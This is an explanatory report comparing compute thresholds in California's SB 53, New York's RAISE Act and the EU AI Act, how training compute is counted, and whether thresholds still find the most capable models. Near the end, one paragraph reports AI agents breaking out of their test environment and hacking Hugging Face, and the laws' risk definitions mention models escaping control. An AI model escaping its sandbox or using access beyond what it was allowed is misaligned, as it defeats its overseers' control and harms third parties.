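California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, succeeded a bill that the governor had vetoed and that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as stricter. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

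All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the company's website and contact details, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most product pages probably cover this already. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

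Large frontier developers have more demanding duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it. Their release reports must summarise the model's risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

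SB 53 endorses the principles of the California report, which advised against basing tiers on facts about the developer. The law does use such a fact, but only to separate companies that have already passed the compute threshold. A start-up with wealthy investors and no product could still train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at Olmo 3's prices and efficiency, and would have to produce only the short report and the incident reports. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

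SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose the compute figure that determines whether the law applies to them, either in the transparency report or to the Office of Emergency Services. Each company works out for itself whether it is covered, much as companies did under an earlier New York AI law that many of them appeared to ignore. So few companies are near 10^26 FLOP that the state can probably guess who they are, but this will get harder as training gets cheaper.

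By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider how early developers can know whether they are covered, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, much as the California report advised. Changing the threshold would still take a new law, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

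### New York copies most of it

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original defined large developers by compute, and that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the final version kept both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

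New York's Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. The safety framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. The Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

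The bill also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company, its offices in the state, its major owners and its contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The new office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The bill doesn't list compute among the statement's required contents, but the office decides what else the form must contain and can write further reporting rules, so New York could ask for compute figures without a new law.

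Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Both count fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 threshold, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, though the wording is somewhat open to interpretation.

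### Illinois, South Korea and Congress

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. Companies whose systems exceed it must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

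The United States still has no federal equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also make developers of advanced models get approval before release, which neither California nor New York requires.

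### The main regimes side by side

| Regime and tier | Threshold | Who is covered | What goes to the public | What goes to the regulator | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies training such models | Nothing | Training plans, security measures, safety test results | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
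| EU AI Act, lower tier | About 10^23 FLOP (indicative), plus the ability to generate certain content | Providers of general-purpose models | Training-content summary | Technical documentation on request, including compute | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation under Annex XIII | Providers of systemic-risk models | Training-content summary; the Commission lists the models | Notification with compute estimate, serious incidents, fuller documentation on request | 2 August 2025 |
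| California SB 53, lower tier | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Short transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, upper tier | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Also summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, lower tier | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Short transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
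| New York RAISE Act, upper tier | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Also summaries of risks from internal use and a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |

All of these regimes use compute to place a model or its developer in a tier, but none requires the developer to publish the compute figure. They also count only training compute. Ansari points out that neither the American order nor the EU Act attaches any duty to inference compute.

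### One model in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

Suppose an American company with $600 million in revenue last year trains a language model using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It has never trained a larger model, and in December 2026 it offers this one to customers in Europe and the United States.

Under EU rules, the model is in the upper tier, at 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold, most likely before pretraining began. It needs a representative in the EU, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content and both sets of documentation. It must also test the model, manage systemic risks, secure the parameters and report serious incidents. Releasing the model under an open-source licence wouldn't remove any of these duties, and the company's revenue doesn't affect the tier.

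The company could contest the classification. The Commission would consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and 3.6 times the threshold is hard to call marginal. The company's best argument would be that the model performs poorly on benchmarks compared with the current leaders, though companies may be reluctant to say this about a new product.

Under California's SB 53, the same model is at 36 per cent of the compute threshold, so it isn't a frontier model and the law requires nothing for it. The company's $600 million in revenue doesn't matter, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, has no compute threshold and could still apply. New York's RAISE Act gives the same result as SB 53, and it doesn't take effect until January.

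If the company later trained the model with another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would reach 10^26, and any further training would make it a frontier model in both states. With $600 million in revenue, the company would then fall into their upper tiers and have to publish a safety framework. With $400 million, it would have to provide the short report and the incident reports. Its EU tier would stay the same in either case.

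The compute figure also matters to the company's customers. A European firm that knows the figure and modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the firm doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. The American company could raise that limit more than threefold by disclosing the figure to its customers, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

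## How is training compute counted?

A figure such as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is always an estimate. Even the software that prepares a program for the chips affects how many operations they perform, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the earlier case for basing rules on compute.

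The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP without explaining how to calculate a model's training compute. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission described two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips used to train it. Providers may use either, or another method that is accurate enough.

### Counting from the model's design

During training, a model handles each token in two steps. In the forward pass it predicts the next token, and in the backward pass the training algorithm works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The total compute is the number of these double passes multiplied by the operations in each. For most large language models, this comes to roughly

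C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four. Two carry the error back to the previous layer, and two work out how the parameter should change and add that to a total for the current batch of text.

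A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The examples also show why the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22. Only the smaller model is above the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models.

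The formula leaves out some work, mainly in the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model about the same size as the one above. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. But Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the formula would be less reliable for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

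### What if only some parameters are active?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model uses only 40 billion parameters per token. Then the calculation becomes

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same text, but its training compute has fallen from 3.6 times the EU threshold to about a third of it. The Commission's short formula uses the total number of parameters, but it is offered only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the provider has to count the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues recommend using only the active parameters in the formula. A developer that used the total would overstate this model's compute tenfold.

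Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for instance to add image recognition to a finished language model without disturbing what it has learned. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the algorithm still passes the error back through it but doesn't calculate a change to it.

### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no information about the model's design:

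C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose a developer uses 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. They run at 40 per cent of their peak for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds:

16,000 × (5.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

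This matches the result for the dense model. Training the version with 40 billion active parameters would take only six and a half days on the same cluster, if the chips ran as efficiently.

Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent of peak. Over the same 65 days, that range would give 1.8 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but not its efficiency, could therefore misestimate the compute by up to a factor of three.

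The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts operations at every precision equally, so a 65-day run with 8-bit numbers would total about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips still reached 40 per cent of their higher peak. There is some reason to count them equally, since according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same number of operations.

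If the cluster grows or shrinks during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, the provider uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

### How large an error is allowed?

Estimates based on hardware records and on a model's design rarely agree this closely. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Hardware records include all the work the chips did, even work that need not be counted, but they miss anything that ran on another company's machines. The design method can separate one stage of training from another, but it requires details of the model and data that developers often keep secret.

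The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For the dense model, the true total could therefore be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold. The margin matters more for a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith, since its true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The guidelines let providers choose the estimation method, provided they don't deliberately pick a low figure.

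To remove that choice, Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. Suppose the methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by the average factor of 1.4. The geometric mean is just over 10^25, so the model would be in the upper tier. But the study's closing guidance recommends the harmonic mean, which is about 9.9 × 10^24 and would put the model in the lower tier. The two means will seldom put a model in different tiers, but a regulator adopting the proposal would have to choose one.

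### What belongs in the total?

Both formulas can be applied to any computation, so someone has to decide which computations to count. That decision can change the total far more than the choice of formula. The Act's preamble mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

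That broad rule applies only to the upper tier. To decide whether a model passes 10^23 FLOP, and so probably counts as general-purpose, the provider needs to count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which means the same model can have two official totals.

Erben and colleagues use a narrower test than the Commission. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on that model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count everything a developer spends on a project, with a few exemptions. They expect developers to move work into whichever activities a law leaves out.

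Post-training is the least disputed item. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the original provider's later training never creates a new model. The count therefore never resets, and a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP enters the upper tier once updates add more than 10^24 FLOP.

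Post-training used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 405B on worked examples took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, post-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably wouldn't have predicted this a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute to produce practice material than to learn from it. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

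### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If this text isn't public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any text the developer throws away. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter dense model to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating all 10 trillion takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 80 per cent of the EU threshold before any training on the text.

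Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that other models could learn from the same text, and that nobody counts the effort that goes into text written by people. They also don't want the rules to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count, so the Commission's reading is closer to the law.

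The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could apparently exclude a large amount of compute from its total by publishing the data it generated. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but only those from others. They suggest that regulators might count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

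Distillation raises a similar problem. It trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually more capable. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues don't either, though they would count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs for the student.

Casper and colleagues consider this a serious loophole. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, but that figure excluded the cost of training this teacher. Under the EU's counting rules, a company could train a very large teacher for its own use and distil it into a student that stays just below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still place the student in the upper tier by its own decision, but no one could tell from the student's compute figure that there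 was a reason to.

### Discarded runs and merged models

The Commission does not count compute used for research whose only contribution is what people learn from it, or for failed experiments in generating data. Erben and colleagues similarly regard abandoned versions of a model as contributions to general knowledge. In its 2024 guidance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already recommended leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that developers sometimes train several models and release only the best.

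The guidelines don't address the choice between finished models, so it is hard to tell how the Commission would treat that last case. Suppose a company trains four full candidates with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and sells one of them. Under the exemption for lessons learned, the total is 9 × 10^24. But the Commission counts discarded text samples because the developer needed all of them to find the good ones, and the same reasoning would bring the total to 3.6 × 10^25.

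When a developer merges models by combining their parameters into a single set, the Commission counts the compute used to produce all of those parameters. Erben and colleagues add that the compute for a shared base model should count only once. For example, if a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a developer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on each of two specialised versions before merging them, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

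Erben and colleagues differ from the Commission on how to count compute for models assembled from existing ones. They consider a developer that combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest using the largest component's figure, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. The Commission's rule appears to require the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could let a developer hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

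The Commission also excludes safety tests, other evaluations and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does count, because it changes the parameters. To avoid discouraging safety work, Casper and colleagues would exempt this training if the developer can show that it doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues warn against any such exemption because safety training and capability training are often hard to separate.

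| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Doesn't count if other models could use the data | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Discarded versions of the model | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
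| Models merged into the final one | Count in full | Count, with any shared base included once | Count, unless others released them for free |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Don't count | Don't count | Don't count |

### One model with three totals

The differences add up. Suppose a company has trained the dense model from the earlier example, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and keeps it as a teacher model. The company uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps 1 trillion of them as training data for the mixture-of-experts model. Training this second model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and post-training adds another 9 × 10^23.

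Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the second model's total is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The Commission would add the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the synthetic text, which brings the total to 1.25 × 10^25 and puts the model in the upper tier. Casper and colleagues would also include the teacher's training, for a total of 4.85 × 10^25. This is more than ten times the lowest total, and even perfect measurement would not close the gap, because the three sets of rules count different parts of the computation.

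A disclosed compute figure means little to a reader who doesn't know which counting rules the developer followed. Whichever rules the developer used, the total doesn't measure how capable the model is.

### When another company trains the model further

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The design formula puts this threshold at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense 400-billion-parameter model. A company that retrained all the parameters would need more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to cross it. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the original compute.

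The ratio is only a guide to the Commission's main concern, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training on a few billion well-chosen tokens might have that effect, at least for one dangerous skill, while using far less than a third of the compute. The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifications. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the running total, the compute would more than double, yet none of them would necessarily cross the one-third threshold.

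Many developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without handing over its parameters, so it can be unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the original provider is the one modifying the model, the one-third rule doesn't apply and the extra compute counts toward the provider's own total.

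California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 per cent of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27.

### When does the developer have to do the sums?

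Developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so they should know roughly how much they will use. The Commission therefore starts the two-week notice period when they make their estimate before pretraining, not when the model crosses the threshold.

The early deadline means the Commission can learn about a model sooner. The dense model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days of its 65-day run. If the two weeks started then, the Commission might not hear about the model until day 32, when training was half finished. Under the actual rule, a provider that made its estimate the day before training began could still send the notice almost two weeks into the run.

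Erben and colleagues tried to identify when a developer can be said to know that it will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing clusters 3 to 12 months before training, but the model's design may still change a lot at that stage. Small trial runs 2 to 6 weeks before training make the estimate more reliable. The researchers chose the point when the company commits its chips to the final run, usually a few days to two weeks before it starts. This does not fully match their summary, where they recommend a first notice when the company allocates its computing capacity, typically three to four weeks ahead, with further reports after training and once the model is final.

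All of this assumes that training has a clear beginning. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, and would then have no single point at which they commit to training it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify could in that case begin when a developer adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep counting. The planned training run for the mixture-of-experts model above would use only about a third of 10^25 FLOP, but the synthetic data would take the total over the threshold. Providers can now be fined for failing to notify, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

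### How does California count?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's copy of the law. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

The law provides no formula or margin of error, and it doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, discarded runs or merged models. A developer could reasonably argue that generating synthetic text is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of the model, and leave that compute out of its count. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to decide these questions itself.

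California's SB 53 counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a movable decimal point. The EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so it could miss some of the compute used to train models partly with whole-number arithmetic. The Commission's instruction to count "all operations" equally may close this gap, but it refers only to differences in floating-point precision.

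Experimental designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, may not fit either definition well. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, but they base that number on the energy saved. Under a rule that counts every operation equally, an addition counts as much as a multiplication, so the reduction should be much smaller.

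California's Department of Technology could propose a counting method when it reviews the law's definitions.

### Proposals for better accounts

Casper and colleagues doubt that any list of inclusions can anticipate every new technique. They propose that each developer submit an itemised report, like a company's financial accounts, that others can audit. The report would justify every estimate and exemption. Developers could estimate what they can't measure. For instance, a company that buys answers from another firm's model won't know how much compute those answers took, but it can estimate it roughly from what it paid and the market price of compute.

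Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate it by machine, which is cheap but uses a lot. If there were only one threshold, the developer could switch from one method to the other to stay below it. Counting so broadly makes it hard to decide where a project begins, because a laboratory's basic research may contribute to several models. They accept that some grey areas are unavoidable. They offer general principles rather than a finished standard, and don't test them on a real company's records.

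Erben and colleagues put more weight on keeping the work manageable. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They reason that thresholds are set in powers of ten, so an error of this size hardly matters. That is true for most models but not for those near the threshold. A developer that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and left out the other 19 per cent of its total would have used about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25.

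They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that the regulator can concentrate on a manageable number of leading models. Many developers near 10^25 would then no longer have to work out whether they exceed the threshold. Those approaching 10^26 would still face the same questions about what to count, and more of their compute would come from synthetic data and post-training.

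## Does a compute threshold still find the most capable models?

A fixed compute threshold can fail in two ways. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, an increasing number of unremarkable models exceed it. As training methods improve, a developer may build one of the best models without exceeding it. In 2025, forecasters estimated the growing number of models above the thresholds. The best evidence about strong models below them came from Anthropic in December 2026.

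### How many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 (median 81). Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would spend on training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In their forecast, each year adds more models than the year before.

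*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projects the size of the largest training run from the money invested in the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010. The median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. More cautious and more aggressive assumptions give a range of 10 to 80 models for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030.

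The start of 2027 is weeks away, so 30 is a rough guide to the present number, though it is a projection from May 2025. Regulators might also count differently from Epoch AI, which treats a base model and its later post-trained versions as one model, so that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once, and leaves out unannounced models.

Whether 165 models above 10^25 FLOP would be too many depends on what the upper tier requires. An office the size of the EU's could read 165 notifications but would find it hard to check 165 sets of safety tests, although many of the models would come from the same few companies and some would no longer be in use. The larger problem is that many of these models wouldn't belong in a tier for the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's highest compute estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the largest training run kept growing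 4.6-fold a year, as in the group's median projection, it would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in two years. A model at the EU threshold would then have used about a two-thousandth of the largest run's compute.

### Strong models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms were the main source of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. The totals include post-training, according to a clarification from the company relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

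This is a problem for California and New York, whose laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If even one of Anthropic's models has passed that figure, the company is a frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework. But release reports are required only for frontier models, so Anthropic can release a Claude model below the threshold without one. A developer that kept every training run below 10^26 would avoid the law altogether. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan expects a developer might be able to do this and stay at the frontier, even without limiting the pace of its research.

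The disclosure is also relevant to the best defence of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler conceded that a fixed number would go out of date, but expected a model trained with far more compute than its contemporaries to still tend to be more capable. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is more than nine times the maximum those Claude models could have used. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4, against 177.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the public ones.

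The evidence doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 used less than a ninth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from outside OpenAI and could be too high. It is safer to conclude that models near the frontier in 2026 fell on both sides of 10^26, which makes that threshold a poor way to identify them.

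Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. Nesov previously estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now thinks several of them used less than 10^26. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their compute, so California would need to rely on estimates like his to work out which models the law covers. It is also not fully clear which compute counts toward the threshold. Anthropic's clarification settles the question of post-training, but a model trained partly on synthetic data could still exceed 10^26 if a regulator counted the compute used to generate that data.

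Anthropic's position on the law has changed along with its compute use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. His explanation is partly a boast, but Anthropic is also asking for rules that would cover more of its own products.

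OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. The state did say that the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But SB 53 also limits its scope by the severity of the harm, and nobody died in the hack, so a lower compute threshold might not have changed the outcome.

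### How quickly does the compute for a given ability fall?

An algorithm becomes more efficient when it produces an equally capable model with fewer operations. This gain is hard to measure because researchers soon replace old benchmarks with harder ones, so few models from different years are tested on the same benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, much as two chess players can be ranked through opponents they have in common. The researchers estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore take

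10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

two years from now. At Olmo 3's prices and efficiency, the cost of such a run would fall from about $200 million to less than $6 million.

Older estimates of the rate are much lower, which means a fixed threshold would take much longer to go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes one doubling every 16 months and still concludes that a fixed threshold will miss efficient models while covering old, inefficient ones.

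| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

An ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^25 after about 15 months at the faster rate, or after more than four years at the slower one. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress fits the faster rate better, as does an outside guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress. McCandlish expects the pace to increase as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

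The sixfold figure may not hold for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain measured on the largest runs may therefore be smaller for someone trying to reproduce the result on a small budget. Distillation makes some models cheap to train, but only after somebody has paid for the teacher model.

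Even at half the estimated pace, though, the threshold would stop marking the same level of capability within a few years. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed to reach that level would fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

### Why doesn't inference compute count?

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. This computation happens after training, and no law covered here counts it toward the training total. The European Commission does, however, count inference that feeds back into training, such as generating practice answers for reinforcement learning.

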